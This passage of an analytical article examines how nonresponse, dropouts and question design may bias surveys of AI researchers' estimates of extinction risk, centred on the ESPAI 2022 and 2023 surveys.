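Here *f* is the fraction of the population in the data, and σ is the standard deviation of the opinion, a measure of how much people differ. ρ is the correlation between being in the data and holding the opinion, which Meng calls the data defect correlation. The formula makes no assumption about how people came to respond. It covers both people missing from the list and people who deleted the email, as long as the population includes them. It does assume respondents report their opinions truthfully.

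In a true random sample ρ is not exactly zero, but it is tiny, and it shrinks as the population grows. When people decide for themselves whether to take part, nothing forces it to shrink. Meng expresses the damage as an effective sample size, the size of the simple random sample that would have the same average squared error. It is at most about

(f ÷ (1 − f)) ÷ ρ²

With a response rate f of 15%, f ÷ (1 − f) is 0.176. If the correlation ρ between responding and the answer a scientist would give is 0.05, ρ² is 1/400, and the effective sample size is 0.176 × 400, or about 70. ESPAI's 2,778 answers could therefore be no more accurate than answers from about 70 randomly chosen scientists who all replied.

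A correlation of 0.05 is weak by most standards, but a correlation between answering and an opinion cannot come close to 1 when few people answer. If 15% respond and half of the population is concerned, it cannot exceed 0.42, even if every respondent is concerned. The table converts several correlations into response ratios for a survey like ESPAI, in which 15% respond and 40% of respondents are concerned.

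| Correlation (ρ) | Response ratio (k) | True share | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.05 | 39% | About 1,760 |
| 0.02 | 1.10 | 38% | About 440 |
| 0.05 | 1.27 | 34% | About 70 |
| 0.10 | 1.62 | 29% | About 18 |
| 0.24 | 3 | 18% | About 3 |

If the correlation between concern and responding is 0.05, 17.5% of concerned authors respond, compared with 13.7% of the others, and the survey overstates concern by about 6 percentage points. A random sample of 70 people would typically be wrong by about the same amount, which is why ESPAI is treated as equivalent to one. However, the random sample's error could go in either direction and would average out over repeated surveys, while ESPAI would overstate concern every time for as long as the correlation lasted.

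The survey still has value with an effective sample size of 70. Even if the share of AI authors who see a serious chance of catastrophe were a third instead of 40%, it would matter for policy. But the calculation shows that the survey is less precise than people assume from a sample of thousands. At this correlation, the error is nearly seven times the standard error of a random sample of the same size, while an ordinary 95% margin of error covers only about two standard errors.

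Meng's own example is the 2016 US presidential election. He compared Donald Trump's support in the Cooperative Congressional Election Study, a large academic survey of voters, with the vote Trump received. The gap implied a correlation of about −0.005, meaning that Trump's voters were very slightly less likely to take part and say they supported him. Even with a correlation that small, answers from 1% of eligible voters, about 2.3 million people, are about as accurate as a random sample of 400. The survey's estimates also tended to miss by more, relative to their stated margins of error, in states with more voters. More data can therefore make people more confident in a wrong estimate, which Meng calls the Big Data Paradox.

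The same problem has since appeared outside politics. Meng's slides, *Data Quantity, Quality, and Privacy*, cite a 2021 *Nature* paper he wrote with Bradley and others, which found that large unrepresentative surveys significantly overestimated how many Americans had been vaccinated against COVID-19.

The correlation cannot be calculated from the answers alone, because they all come from people who responded. Meng could calculate it only because the votes had been counted, and he suggests using values from past elections as a guide to future ones. Vaccination surveys can also be checked against an official count. There will never be such a count of what all 18,459 authors believed in October 2023, so the 0.05 is an illustration, and the true value for ESPAI could be smaller, larger or negative.

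Comparing surveys by effective sample size depends on what we assume about who responded. The UCL survey analysed answers from about 4% of the people it emailed. If its correlation was also 0.05, its 4,260 answers have an effective sample size of about 18, far below ESPAI's 70. But if both surveys had a response ratio of 1.27 and the same share of concerned respondents, they have the same bias and both have an effective sample size of about 70. The UCL survey's correlation is then only about 0.025, because the same response ratio produces a smaller correlation when the response rate is lower. Whether the UCL survey's lower response rate makes it less trustworthy therefore depends on whether its respondents were a more selective group, which the response rate doesn't show.

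### How well response rates predict bias

Groves and Peytcheva (2008), in *The impact of nonresponse rates on nonresponse bias*, gathered 59 studies designed to estimate the size of nonresponse bias. According to the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, this analysis found very little correlation between the nonresponse rate and the measured bias.

The National Academies conclude from this and two earlier studies that bias does not rise steadily with nonresponse. Organisers who spend more money and effort on getting people to answer may therefore raise the response rate without reducing the bias.

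Raising the response rate can make the bias worse. Suppose a survey invites 1,000 scientists, of whom 300 are concerned about AI risk and 700 are not. If 10% of each group answers the first invitation, the survey correctly estimates that 30% are concerned. The organisers then send a reminder that stresses how much the results matter for preventing disasters. After the reminder, 30% of the concerned scientists and 15% of the unconcerned have answered. The response rate has nearly doubled, from 10% to 19.5%, but the estimated share who are concerned has risen to 46%.

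The weak relationship is to be expected from the covariance formula, because a survey has one response rate but a separate covariance for every question. If academics answer more often than company researchers, the results of a question about where people work will be badly biased, while the results of a question on which the two groups agree may not be biased at all. Likewise, the bias in ESPAI's extinction figures could be quite different from the bias in its forecasts of when AI will be able to fold laundry.

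Groves and Peytcheva's finding should only slightly reassure people who run surveys with low response rates. It means that ESPAI's 15% response rate is not, by itself, a reason to think its results are wrong, but the finding gives no reason to think they are right. Because 85% of the invited authors did not respond, a large error would be much harder to rule out than in a survey that most people answered.

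## Why views on AI risk may decide who takes part

A response ratio of 2 would mean that concerned scientists answer twice as often as unconcerned ones. Leverage-salience theory, which Groves, Singer and Corning set out in *Leverage-Saliency Theory of Survey Participation* (2000), offers a possible reason. It holds that people weigh the features of a survey, such as its topic, sponsor, length and payment, and that the same feature can matter a great deal to one person and very little to another. The weight a person gives to a feature is its leverage, which can count for or against taking part. A feature's salience is how prominent it is in the request. For example, the topic can't attract a researcher who loves discussing AI risk if the email doesn't mention it.

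As an example with invented numbers, suppose each invited author multiplies the leverage of every feature of the survey by its salience, adds up the results and answers if the total is above zero. The email mentions the survey's length and payment prominently, so both have a salience of 1. For everyone, the length has a leverage of −3 and the payment +2. The topic of extinction has a leverage of +4 for a worried author and −1 for a sceptical one. If the email names the topic just as prominently, the worried author's total is +3 and she answers, while the sceptic's is −2 and he doesn't. If the email leaves the topic out, its salience is 0, so both totals are −1 and neither author answers. If the organisers then raise the payment until its leverage is +4, both totals are +1 and both authors answer.

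Groves, Singer and Corning tested the theory by offering people cash to take part in a survey. The cash raised participation less among people whose involvement in the community was already a likely motive for taking part. They concluded that serious nonresponse error arises when people who give different weight to a feature of the survey also answer its main questions differently. A survey about human extinction from AI would meet that condition if the topic attracts worried scientists more than others.

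People say that a survey's topic affects whether they take part. In *Toward a Benefit-Cost Theory of Survey Participation*, Singer (2011) reports the reasons people gave when interviewers asked whether they would take part in another survey. Those who were willing mentioned wanting their opinions heard, contributing to research, the payment and an interest in the topic. Those who were unwilling mostly said they were not interested, had too little time or wanted to protect their privacy. Keusch, in *The role of topic interest and topic salience in online panel web surveys*, cites a German study in which 92% of 2,000 respondents called an interesting topic an important or very important reason for taking part. But everyone in these studies had already agreed to answer a survey, and people may not know what made them decide.

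### Experiments on topic and sponsor

An experiment avoids that problem by varying the request and comparing who responds. *The Role of Topic Interest in Survey Participation Decisions* (Groves, Presser and Dipko, 2004) sampled five populations with known links to particular topics, using five survey topics and two payment conditions. It examined whether people cooperate more when a topic interests them, whether money weakens that tendency, and whether the tendency distorts the survey's main results. *The Presentation of a Web Survey, Nonresponse and Measurement Error* (Tourangeau, Groves and colleagues, 2009) cites the experiment as evidence that people are more likely to respond when the topic interests them.

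In a 2006 test, Groves and others posted questionnaires to members of the American Birding Association, contributors to the World Wildlife Fund (WWF) and the general public. They told some people that the survey was about birdwatching and others that it was about the design of indoor shopping malls. When the topic was birds, Birding Association members responded at much higher rates than the other two groups. The stated topic also affected the survey's results. WWF contributors who answered the "birds" version were much more likely to report having gone birdwatching in the past year than those who answered the "malls" version. Enclosing $2 with the questionnaire reduced this difference.

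Nonresponse bias may not explain all of that result. The birdwatching questionnaire had a large picture of a bird on its cover, which may have reminded people of trips they would otherwise have forgotten. The experiment was also the only one of several by the same group in which the stated topic had a significant effect.

Tourangeau and his colleagues then ran a larger test and mostly did not find the effect. In early 2007 they surveyed 3,000 members of two opt-in web panels about their attitudes, including views on gun control. A month later they invited the same people to a second survey without revealing the connection. They randomly varied the stated topic (crime prevention or gun control policies) and the sponsor, which was one of three invented organisations. The topic made almost no difference to the response rate, which was 67.8% for crime prevention and 67.0% for gun control. The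 rate was 66.0% when the sponsor was the "National Coalition of Gun Owners", 68.2% when it was the "National Coalition for Victims of Gun Violence" and 68.0% when it was a neutral research centre.

Because everyone had answered the first survey, Tourangeau and colleagues could also compare the views of people who answered the second survey with those of people who did not. When the gun owners' group sponsored the second survey, 60% of respondents and 62% of nonrespondents favoured gun control over gun rights. When the victims' group did, the figures were 59% and 62%. These percentages imply that supporters of gun control were about 0.97 and 0.96 times as likely to respond as everyone else, so *k* was close to 1 even when the sponsor had an obvious position.

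The best evidence here against the idea that people choose surveys by topic and sponsor comes from people who had volunteered to take surveys regularly and had just completed one. The number of panels they belonged to and the number of invitations they had refused in the past year predicted their response far better than their opinion of the sponsor did. A machine-learning researcher who gets one unexpected email from strangers has no such habit of taking surveys, so the topic may matter more to her.

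The sponsor did influence the answers. When the gun owners' group was the sponsor, respondents were less favourable to gun control than they had been in the first survey. A recognisable sponsor can therefore distort a result without changing who responds, and raising the response rate would not correct this.

### The argument that surveys overstate concern

The usual argument that surveys of AI researchers overstate concern has three premises. Worried scientists find AI risk more interesting than other scientists do, they can tell that the survey is about it, and enough of them take part for that reason to skew the results.

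Worried scientists are plausibly more interested in AI risk, but a researcher who thinks the idea of extinction is nonsense may also be eager to say so. According to AI Impacts, ESPAI respondents who had thought a lot about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines gave risk estimates that were similar to or somewhat higher than those of respondents who had thought less about them. So among those who answered, interest goes with only slightly more worry, although the link could be stronger or weaker among all the authors on the list.

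Who responds also depends on whether the topic named in the invitation interests them. ESPAI 2023 invited people to a survey on "the future of AI progress", and nearly everyone who publishes at a machine-learning conference has some interest in that, whatever they think about extinction. The same invitation sent to chemists would attract mainly those who already follow AI. If those chemists are more worried than their colleagues, the survey would overstate concern among chemists, even though the invitation never mentioned risk.

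### What invited authors could tell about ESPAI

AI Impacts most directly disputes the premise that worried authors know what the survey is about. Its invitation did not mention risk, and AI Impacts expects that most recipients did not know the survey asked about risk until they opened it. It concedes that some could have found out by recognising the organisers, remembering an earlier round, following links in the email or looking at the questions before deciding whether to take part.

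The links are unlikely to have made people's views on AI risk affect whether they took part. They led to pages about earlier surveys. The summary of the 2016 survey discussed only when AI would reach various milestones, and the page about the 2022 survey covered extinction, but not near the top.

Seeing the questions could have had a larger effect on who took part. People could see three pages before they had to answer anything, and the third mentioned human extinction. Of those who opened the questionnaire, 492 people (about 15%) left without answering anything. If they all left because they thought the risk was negligible, adding them back would lower the share who gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 10% chance from 38% to about 32%. The share who gave at least 5% would fall from 57.8% to about 49%, which would put the median just below 5%. This is a worst case, and most of the 492 probably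 left for other reasons, many of them before reaching the third page. But it shows that AI Impacts is only partly right to call the possible bias from people leaving at this stage small.

The possibility that invited authors recognised the organisers is harder to rule out. Scientific American reports that AI Impacts has received money from Open Philanthropy and Effective Altruism Funds. Both support effective altruism, a movement that aims to do as much good as possible with limited resources and treats AI as one of the main threats to humanity's survival. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a researcher and journalist who studies the movement's campaigns on AI, told the magazine that some people in AI are uncomfortable with the movement's focus on existential risk. An author who knew about the connection could guess the survey's topic from the sender's name alone.

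In 2022, Grace varied the logos and affiliations on her invitations. The options included the University of Oxford, the Future of Humanity Institute (an Oxford centre that studied existential risk), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI, a Californian organisation that warns of extinction from AI), AI Impacts and none at all. Before reminders, every combination of logos had a response rate of 8–9%. Response rates varied more between stated affiliations, but in no pattern that made sense to her. She says this was "not a careful scientific experiment", because she was trying to raise the response rate and changed other parts of the email as she went along.

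Even if the trial had been careful, similar response rates would not show that the logo had no effect on who responded, because a logo can attract some people and put off as many others. Suppose that 40% of authors are concerned and that 8.5% of each group answer an email with no logo. If a MIRI logo raises the rate among the concerned to 11.5% and lowers it among the rest to 6.5%, the overall rate is still 8.5%, but 54% of respondents are now concerned and *k* is nearly 1.8. To detect such a shift, Grace would have had to compare the answers people gave after seeing each logo, as Tourangeau and his colleagues did with their sponsors, but AI Impacts reports only the response rates.

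Some better evidence suggests that recognition made little difference. Only four respondents in 2024 mentioned Grace by name in their comments. The 2016 survey found the same median chance of an extremely bad outcome as the 2023 one, although hardly anyone had heard of AI Impacts in 2016, according to the organisation. In 2023, AI Impacts also compared groups that seemed more likely to recognise the organisers, such as people who had studied in the United States or worked in industry, with groups that seemed less likely to, and the median in each was at least 5%. Both comparisons use the median, though, which can stay at 5% while the share of worried respondents changes considerably.

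### How many people would have to act on it

Even if some worried authors recognise a survey, they may be too few to matter. Suppose that a share *q* of the concerned authors recognise it and that this makes them *m* times as likely to answer, while everyone else answers at the usual rate. The response ratio is then

k = 1 + q × (m − 1)

If one in ten concerned authors recognises the survey and becomes three times as likely to answer, *k* is 1 + 0.1 × 2 = 1.2. With ESPAI's response rate, about 45% of those who recognised it would have taken part, compared with 15% of everyone else.

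| Share of concerned authors who recognise the survey (q) | k if recognition makes them twice as likely to answer | k if three times | k if five times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.05 | 1.10 | 1.20 |
| 10% | 1.10 | 1.20 | 1.40 |
| 25% | 1.25 | 1.50 | 2.00 |
| 50% | 1.50 | 2.00 | 3.00 |

A *k* of 2 or more therefore requires many worried authors to recognise the survey or a very strong reaction from those who do. Neither seems likely for ESPAI 2023, given how vague the invitation was. A *k* of 1.1 or 1.2 is much more plausible and would be enough to overturn the claim that half of AI researchers see at least a 10% chance of extinction. The calculation leaves out unconcerned authors who recognise the survey and refuse, and they would raise *k* further.

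AI Impacts accepts that people who work on AI safety are probably more likely to take part, but argues that there are too few of them to affect the results strongly. Only 10.3% of respondents said they had been particularly interested in the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. Even if all of them gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 10% chance, about 31% of the other respondents must have done so too.

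That is a good answer to the suggestion that a small group of activists produced the result, but a weaker answer to the argument from topic interest, which also applies to the other worried respondents. A researcher who occasionally reads about AI risk may be only slightly more willing than her colleagues to take a 16-minute survey about the future of AI, but there are many more researchers like her than safety specialists.

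### Researchers who refused, and one who regretted taking part

Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, was among the roughly 20,000 people invited to ESPAI 2023, but he declined after reading the questions. He told Scientific American that, as in earlier years, many of them came from an "AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". He objected particularly to questions that required respondents to assume that people will eventually build machines that can outperform humans at every task, an assumption that not every AI researcher accepts. He liked some of the questions, but thought the survey focused on how much to worry instead of supporting a careful analysis of the risks.

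His refusal shows that a researcher's views can keep him out of the data. It probably raised reported concern very slightly, but this is uncertain because he objected to how the organisers framed the questions and did not give his own estimate of the risk. Someone can think extinction is a serious possibility and still refuse to put a number on it.

Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, took part but later regretted it, because he thought the survey encouraged baseless speculation about extinction and distracted people from more urgent problems. AI Impacts argues that if many people had refused because they expected questions about extinction, many others would have quit on reaching those questions, and few did. But van Erven disliked the questions and still took part. Someone who has already spent ten minutes on a survey and will get $50 for finishing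 has more reason to continue than someone who has only just opened the email.

In 2024 the organisers added a link through which people who did not want to take part could quickly say why. Only 12 people out of tens of thousands used it. Two of them gave reasons connected with their opinions. They wanted to prevent such research from encouraging calls for a slowdown in AI, or from drawing attention away from "systemic problems" towards more distant risks. AI Impacts says this tiny poll might suggest that about 10% of nonrespondents refuse because of their opinions, but doubts the figure is that high.

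If the figure were 10% for ESPAI 2023, about 1,570 authors would have refused for this reason. If none of them would have given extremely bad outcomes at least a 10% chance, and the other nonrespondents hold the same views as the respondents, the true share would be about 35% instead of 38%. AI Impacts is therefore right that such refusals would change that result only slightly. On the question about losing control of AI, however, the share would fall from a majority of 51% to about 47%.

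### Worried scientists who stay away

Some reasons for refusing could make a survey understate concern. A researcher who works long hours on AI safety may have no time for questionnaires. An employee of an AI company may not want to tell strangers that she thinks her employer's product could kill people. Someone else may be very worried but think surveys achieve nothing, or suspect that a newspaper will misuse the result.

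These reasons lower reported concern only if they keep away more worried people than unworried ones, and being busy may not do that. Margaret Mitchell, who ignored her ESPAI invitation, told Scientific American that she generally doesn't reply when strangers email her asking for more work. She suspects that surveys like this attract more junior people and others who are keen to have their voices heard. If she is right, the absence of busy people may raise reported concern, because the ESPAI respondents with the longest careers were less likely than others to give extremely bad outcomes a 5% chance.

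There is a stronger case that employers affect who takes part. Singer found that people were less willing to take part in a survey when they thought others might find out their answers, and that they tended to see some chance of this even after a fairly strong promise of confidentiality. ESPAI sent each author a private link and paid respondents, so a cautious employee might wonder whether the organisers could connect her name with her answers. If employees feel freer to praise their company's technology than to call it dangerous, this worry would make the survey understate concern about AI risk.

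Some worried employees do speak publicly, however. While working at Anthropic, Evan Hubinger published his estimate that the chance of extinction is more than 10%. The L.A. Times also reports that employees of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed an open letter in July 2026 calling for a global slowdown in AI development. People willing to sign such a letter would probably be willing to answer a confidential survey. It is unknown how many of their colleagues agree with them but say nothing.

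### When everyone knows the topic

ESPAI's organisers tried to hide its focus on risk, but the topic was obvious at the Harvard event in March 2026. Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, spoke about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book he wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky. The event's organisers publicised the talk mainly to Harvard's Faculty of Arts and Sciences and a bookshop's mailing list. About 180 people came, and 89 of them answered the same questions before and after the talk.

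*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, by Soares and the event's moderator, Greg Kestin, reports that 57% of these people put the chance of human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment at 40% or more before the talk. Their mean answer was 50.5%, compared with 16.2% in ESPAI 2023. The medians were further apart, at 40–60% and 5%.

Besides the progress in AI between the two surveys, several differences in who was asked and how could have contributed to the gap:

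- Only eight of the 89 people were faculty or academic researchers. A quarter worked outside both science and academia, and 15% were retired.
- The Harvard question told people to assume that AI companies would proceed "largely unimpeded by external intervention". ESPAI's question had no such condition.
- The Harvard audience chose from seven ranges, only two of which were below 20%, while ESPAI respondents typed in a number. A list like this may lead people who have no firm estimate to choose something in the middle.

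Kestin and Soares also asked a question that other surveys had asked in the same words. Before the talk, 93% of the audience agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, compared with 70% of US voters in 2023 and about 40% of Harvard undergraduates in 2024. These gaps could come from differences in population or date, but not in wording, and the gap with the undergraduates seems too large for the date alone to explain.

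Attendees who had heard little or nothing about the subject before were about as worried at the start as those who knew it well, though only 16 of the 89 were in the first group. People may have come because they were already worried, or at least willing to believe the book's title, regardless of how much they knew. If the same is true of scientists who answer surveys, asking respondents how familiar they are with AI risk would not reliably identify those who took part because they were worried.

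Organisers of any new survey will find it harder to keep the topic vague than AI Impacts did in 2023. According to the L.A. Times, warnings from Anthropic researchers in September 2026 caught the attention of many people outside the field. A scientist who receives an email about "the future of AI" this autumn may well guess that the survey will ask about extinction. This is an inference, as nobody seems to have tested how scientists now read such an invitation. The publicity could also prompt sceptics to answer.

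Comparisons with earlier surveys would also become less reliable. Suppose that 30% of scientists are concerned before and after the headlines, and that those who recognise the survey are three times as likely to answer. If the share of concerned scientists who recognise it rises from 10% to 50%, *k* rises from 1.2 to 2, and the share of respondents who are concerned rises from 34% to 46%. A newspaper would report a sharp increase in alarm among scientists, even though none had changed their minds.

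## Who answers the questions about extinction

Only 661 of the 2,778 participants in ESPAI 2023 answered the question about humans losing control of advanced AI. The others may have been assigned a different version of the question by the software, skipped it, left before reaching it, or had their answers removed by the analysts.

Randomly assigning some respondents to a different version of the survey increases sampling error but cannot bias the result, because the assignment is unrelated to their views. Skipthe question, leaving early and having an answer removed can bias it, because people who think extinction is absurd may be the ones who leave the box empty, close the window or type a joke that is later removed.

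Almost all of the missing answers in 2023 came from random assignment. Half of the respondents were meant to get a general question about AI causing human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment. A quarter got a version about losing control, and a quarter got a version limited to the next 100 years. One of the three questions was answered by 2,637 people, or 95% of all respondents. Of the other 141 people, 128 did not finish the survey, and Grace and colleagues removed two answers because they were below 0 or above 100. If everyone who answered also finished, about 11 people reached the question and skipped it.

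Removing answers affected other results more. Grace and colleagues dropped up to 1,356 of 17,793 answers about when AI will reach various milestones, mostly because they were incomplete or gave an event a lower probability for a later date than for an earlier one. The UCL team removed a fifth of its completed surveys, which could have had a larger effect because it affected every question.

The table follows respondents through the two most recent rounds for which these counts are available. The "long-run question" is about the effects of high-level machine intelligence and went to all participants.

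| | ESPAI 2022 | ESPAI 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Answered at least one question | 738 | 2,778 |
| Answered a question about the timing of milestones | 711 | 2,752 |
| Answered the long-run question | 559 | 2,704 |
| Finished the survey | 536 (73%) | 2,650 (95%) |
| Answered any version of the extinction question | 311 | 2,637 |
| Answered the version about losing control | 162 | 661 |

### The dispute over 162 answers

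The claim that half of AI researchers see at least a 10% chance of extinction became popular after the 2022 survey, in which the median answer to the question about losing control was 10%. Critics pointed out that only 162 of the 738 respondents, or 4% of the roughly 4,271 people invited, had answered that question.

The criticism seems to go back to an article by Mathias Sundin, a Swedish technology writer. Upcarta's *No, 50% of AI researchers don't believe there is a 10% risk* (2023), a listing of the article on a link-sharing site, dates it to 9 May 2023 and shows that the next day Michael Wooldridge, an Oxford computer scientist, called it worth reading.

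AI Impacts replied to this kind of criticism in its FAQ of 31 October 2025, which explains that the software showed each version to a random subset of respondents. Grace (2022) had already mentioned in *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* that the two extinction questions used that year went to different people.

The reply is right about the 4%, which counts people who were never meant to see the question as if they had refused to answer it. A fairer estimate compares the 162 answers with the number of people who would have seen the question if everyone invited had taken part and finished. Grace and colleagues say that over 90% of those who saw each question answered it, so between 162 and 180 people saw this one, or 30–34% of the 536 who finished. The same share of the 4,271 people invited is about 1,290 to 1,430, and the 162 answers are 11–13% of that number.

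Other parts of the criticism still hold. Half of 162 is 81 people, and even a perfectly random sample of 162 has a margin of error of about 8 percentage points. Roughly everyone in the 2023 survey answered some version of the extinction question, but in 2022 only a subset of participants received either version, according to *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022), AI Impacts' web page reporting the results. The 311 people who answered one that year make up 42% of respondents.

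The claim also relied on the version of the question that produced the most alarming result. The general question about extinction from AI had a median of 5% among the 149 people who answered it, so at least half of them gave 5% or less. The question about extinction from losing control of AI had a higher median, even though that outcome cannot be more likely than extinction from AI of any kind. Grace suggests that this may be due to chance, because different people answered each question and the median was close to the divide between 5% and 10%. AI Impacts adds that people may find a specific story more convincing than a vague one.

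The larger 2023 survey found the same pattern, with 51% of respondents giving a probability of at least 10% on the question about losing control and 47% on the general one. That gap could still be due to chance. But the 51% shows that the 2022 result was not a fluke of the small number of answers, at least as a description of the people who respond to these surveys.

The pattern also slightly weakens an AI Impacts argument for combining the versions. Someone who gives extinction a 5% chance within 100 years should give it at least 5% over all time, so AI Impacts concludes that the whole group's median for the general risk is at least 5%. This assumes that people would answer the versions consistently, which the 2022 medians give some reason to doubt.

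### Leaving before the end

A much larger share of respondents left the survey before finishing in 2022 (202 of 738) than in 2023 (128 of 2,778).

Most of the people who dropped out of the 2022 survey seem to have done so before answering the long-run question. That question came in the third of seven parts in AI Impacts' questionnaire, after questions about when machines would outperform people and whether AI would speed up technological progress. It got 179 fewer answers than the survey had respondents, and if everyone who finished the survey answered it, only 23 people dropped out afterwards. Some of the 179 may have stopped when they read the words "human extinction". Others may have been tired of guessing dates. The counts don't show how many stopped for either reason.

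Extinction did not come up before the third page of the 2023 survey, but some of the 492 people who opened it and answered nothing could have guessed the theme earlier. The welcome page of the very similar 2022 questionnaire described the survey as a study of progress in AI and named Katja Grace, with her AI Impacts email address, as the person in charge of the data. In 2023, about half of the respondents were asked about a list of eleven possible harms before the long-run question. AI Impacts describes these as everyday risks such as misinformation and inequality, but one was a powerful AI system causing a catastrophe because its goals were wrong.

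A person who answered nothing had to click past two pages of questions to reach the third. Someone curious about the survey's purpose might do that, but someone who opened the link on a phone between meetings probably would not. So most of the 492 probably never saw the word "extinction", although nobody seems to have published how far they got.

### The worst case for the median

AI Impacts tested whether respondents who quit the survey or skipped questions could have changed its 2023 medians. It assumed that the 5% of respondents who did not finish were the 5% least concerned about extinction, and that the least concerned 5% of those who finished skipped the extinction question.

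With 100 respondents, the true median is about the 50th answer, counting up from the lowest. If the five lowest answers are missing, that answer becomes the 45th of the remaining 95, or roughly the 47.5th percentile. If about ten are missing, it becomes the 40th of 90, or roughly the 45th percentile. AI Impacts took the 47.5th percentile of answers to the long-run question and the 45th percentile of the combined answers to the three versions of the extinction question, and both were still 5%.

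The calculation is sound but more pessimistic than necessary. Only 74 respondents are missing from the long-run question and 141 from the extinction questions. If all of them would have given the lowest answers, the true medians would be at about the 49th and 47th percentiles of the answers given.

The general formula, where *m* is the share of people missing, is

percentile of the true median = (0.5 − m) ÷ (1 − m)

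On the long-run question in 2023, 42.2% of answers were below 5%, so the median stays at 5% or more as long as *m* is no higher than about 13.5%. AI Impacts calculated that *m* was under 3%, so people who left partway through could not have pushed the median below 5%. But that calculation leaves out the 492 people who looked at the survey and answered nothing. Including them raises *m* to 17%, which would put the median just below 5% if everyone missing would have answered below 5%.

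The same reasoning is much less reassuring for 2022. That year, 179 of 738 respondents did not answer the long-run question, so *m* is 24% and the true median could be as low as the 34th percentile of the answers given. AI Impacts reports that 25% of those who answered gave extremely bad outcomes a 0% chance and 48% gave at least 10%. The 34th percentile is therefore above zero, but these figures do not show whether it reaches 5%. It does if about 66% of the answers were 5% or more, which requires another 18% between 5% and 10%. In 2023, nearly 20% of answers were in that range. If the same was true in 2022, the true median would still be at least 5%, but only just. AI Impacts has published the anonymised data, so anyone could check.

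The survey does not establish that half of AI researchers give extinction a chance of at least 10%, because those who left early might have answered differently. If they had stayed and seen the question as often as those who finished, about 61 more people would have answered it. Assuming that exactly half of the 162 people who did answer gave at least 10%, the share in the combined group would be 36% if none of the 61 did and 64% if all of them did.

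Respondents leaving the survey early could explain why the share who gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 10% chance fell from 48% in 2022 to 38% in 2023. If everyone missing from the long-run question was unconcerned, the share among all respondents was 36% in 2022 and 37% in 2023, so it didn't fall. It is unlikely that all of them were unconcerned, but if early leaving caused even half of the fall, researchers' opinions changed little.

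If early exits from the survey biased the 2022 results, they more likely raised reported concern than lowered it, because researchers who find questions about extinction ridiculous have an extra reason to stop. But fatigue affects worried researchers too, and the size of any bias is unknown.

### People who have no number to give

All these calculations assume that each respondent has a probability in mind. Some scientists may have no idea how likely extinction is, or may think any number would be meaningless.

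A survey's result can depend on how it treats scientists who have no view. Suppose that 30 of 100 scientists think the chance of extinction is at least 10%, 40 think it is lower, and 30 have no view. If the organisers offer a "don't know" option and exclude those who choose it, the share who put the chance at 10% or more is 30 of 70, or 43%. If they include them, the share is 30%. If there is no such option, the result depends on what those 30 enter, and could be anywhere from 30% to 60%.

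The long-run question in AI Impacts' 2022 questionnaire had no "don't know" option. On the welcome page, AI Impacts acknowledged that many questions were very uncertain and asked people for their best guesses. The question had five boxes, one for each outcome, which started at zero and had to add up to 100%. A respondent with no view could put everything on "more or less neutral", which would record a 0% chance of an extremely bad outcome. Or she could treat the outcomes as equally likely and enter 20% for each, which would place her among the 48% who gave extremely bad outcomes at least 10%. In 2023, people had to answer this question to continue, so the 100% response rate among those who saw it does not show that they all had an opinion.

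A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum post *four mindset disagreements behind existential risk* argues that researchers will answer a survey with a number that does not represent any probability they hold. The commenter was replying to someone who had noticed that machine-learning researchers do not talk in public as if half of them saw a 10% chance that their work would end in catastrophe. This is a reasonable explanation of the mismatch, but the commenter gives no data on how many researchers it applies to.

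Some evidence suggests that people's estimates are easy to change. Grace and colleagues cite an experiment by Karger and others in which college graduates gave estimates of the risk from AI nearly a million times lower after seeing examples of unlikely events, such as being killed by lightning. AI Impacts replies that it knows of only one study that found this effect, and that someone who means 0.0001% would be more likely to enter 0% or 1% than 5%. The second point seems right for people who have a tiny probability in mind, but it doesn't address those with no particular probability in mind, who may enter 5% just to say that they think extinction is unlikely but aren't sure.

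A search found no survey of scientists or AI experts that reported how many chose "don't know" on extinction, though one may exist. The nearest substitute is in ESPAI 2023, which offered "I don't understand" as an answer when it asked how concerning each of the eleven scenarios was. According to Grace and colleagues, between 2 and 22 of about 1,345 people chose it for each scenario, and the analysts removed those answers. That is at most 1.6%, but it leaves out any researchers who understood the question and had no idea of the answer.

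More people skip a question when they have to write the answer. In the survey by O'Donovan and colleagues, 542 of the 4,260 respondents, or 13%, left the question about their main worry blank. Some may have had no worries, and others may not have wanted to type. Including the blanks lowers the share who named existential risk from 3.4% to 3.0%.

ESPAI has no "don't know" option, and nobody knows whether this makes it overstate or understate concern. The effect depends on how many undecided respondents enter zero and how many enter something like 5% or 20%. Organisers could find out by offering the option to a random half of respondents, reporting how many chose it, and comparing the two halves to see what undecided people enter when they have to give a number.

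## What comparisons with nonrespondents show

Nonrespondents' opinions are unknown, but they usually have a web page and a list of publications, which organisers can use to check whether they resemble respondents. For ESPAI 2023, Grace and colleagues took random samples of 369 respondents and 589 nonrespondents. They used public information to make their best guess at each person's gender, region, number of citations, PhD start year, and whether they worked in industry or academia.

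People in industry were 61% as common among respondents as among nonrespondents, and women were 66% as common. Authors with at least 1,000 citations were 69% as likely to respond as the average author, and people in Asia were 84% as likely. The paper's abstract says that most groups responded at similar rates, which understates these differences.

The figures are rough because the samples contained few people from some groups. Only about one in ten authors was a woman, for example. If women made up 10% of the nonrespondents, the comparison included about 59 women who had not answered and 24 who had. With numbers this small, a ratio of 66% is barely within the range that chance could produce if women responded as often as men.

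A difference in response rates distorts the result only if the groups also hold different views. The table sets the two side by side.

| Group | How often they responded | Their answers about risk | Likely effect on reported concern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 66% as common among respondents as among nonrespondents | Less extreme outcomes, both good and bad | Slightly too high |
| People in industry | 61% as common among respondents as among nonrespondents | Median chance of extinction 5%, the same as in academia | Little or none on the median |
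| Authors with 1,000 or more citations | 69% of the average rate | 59.0% gave extremely bad outcomes at least 5%, compared with 57.8% of all respondents | Almost none |
| People in Asia | 84% of the average rate | Median chance of extinction 10%, compared with 5% for North America and Europe | Slightly too low |

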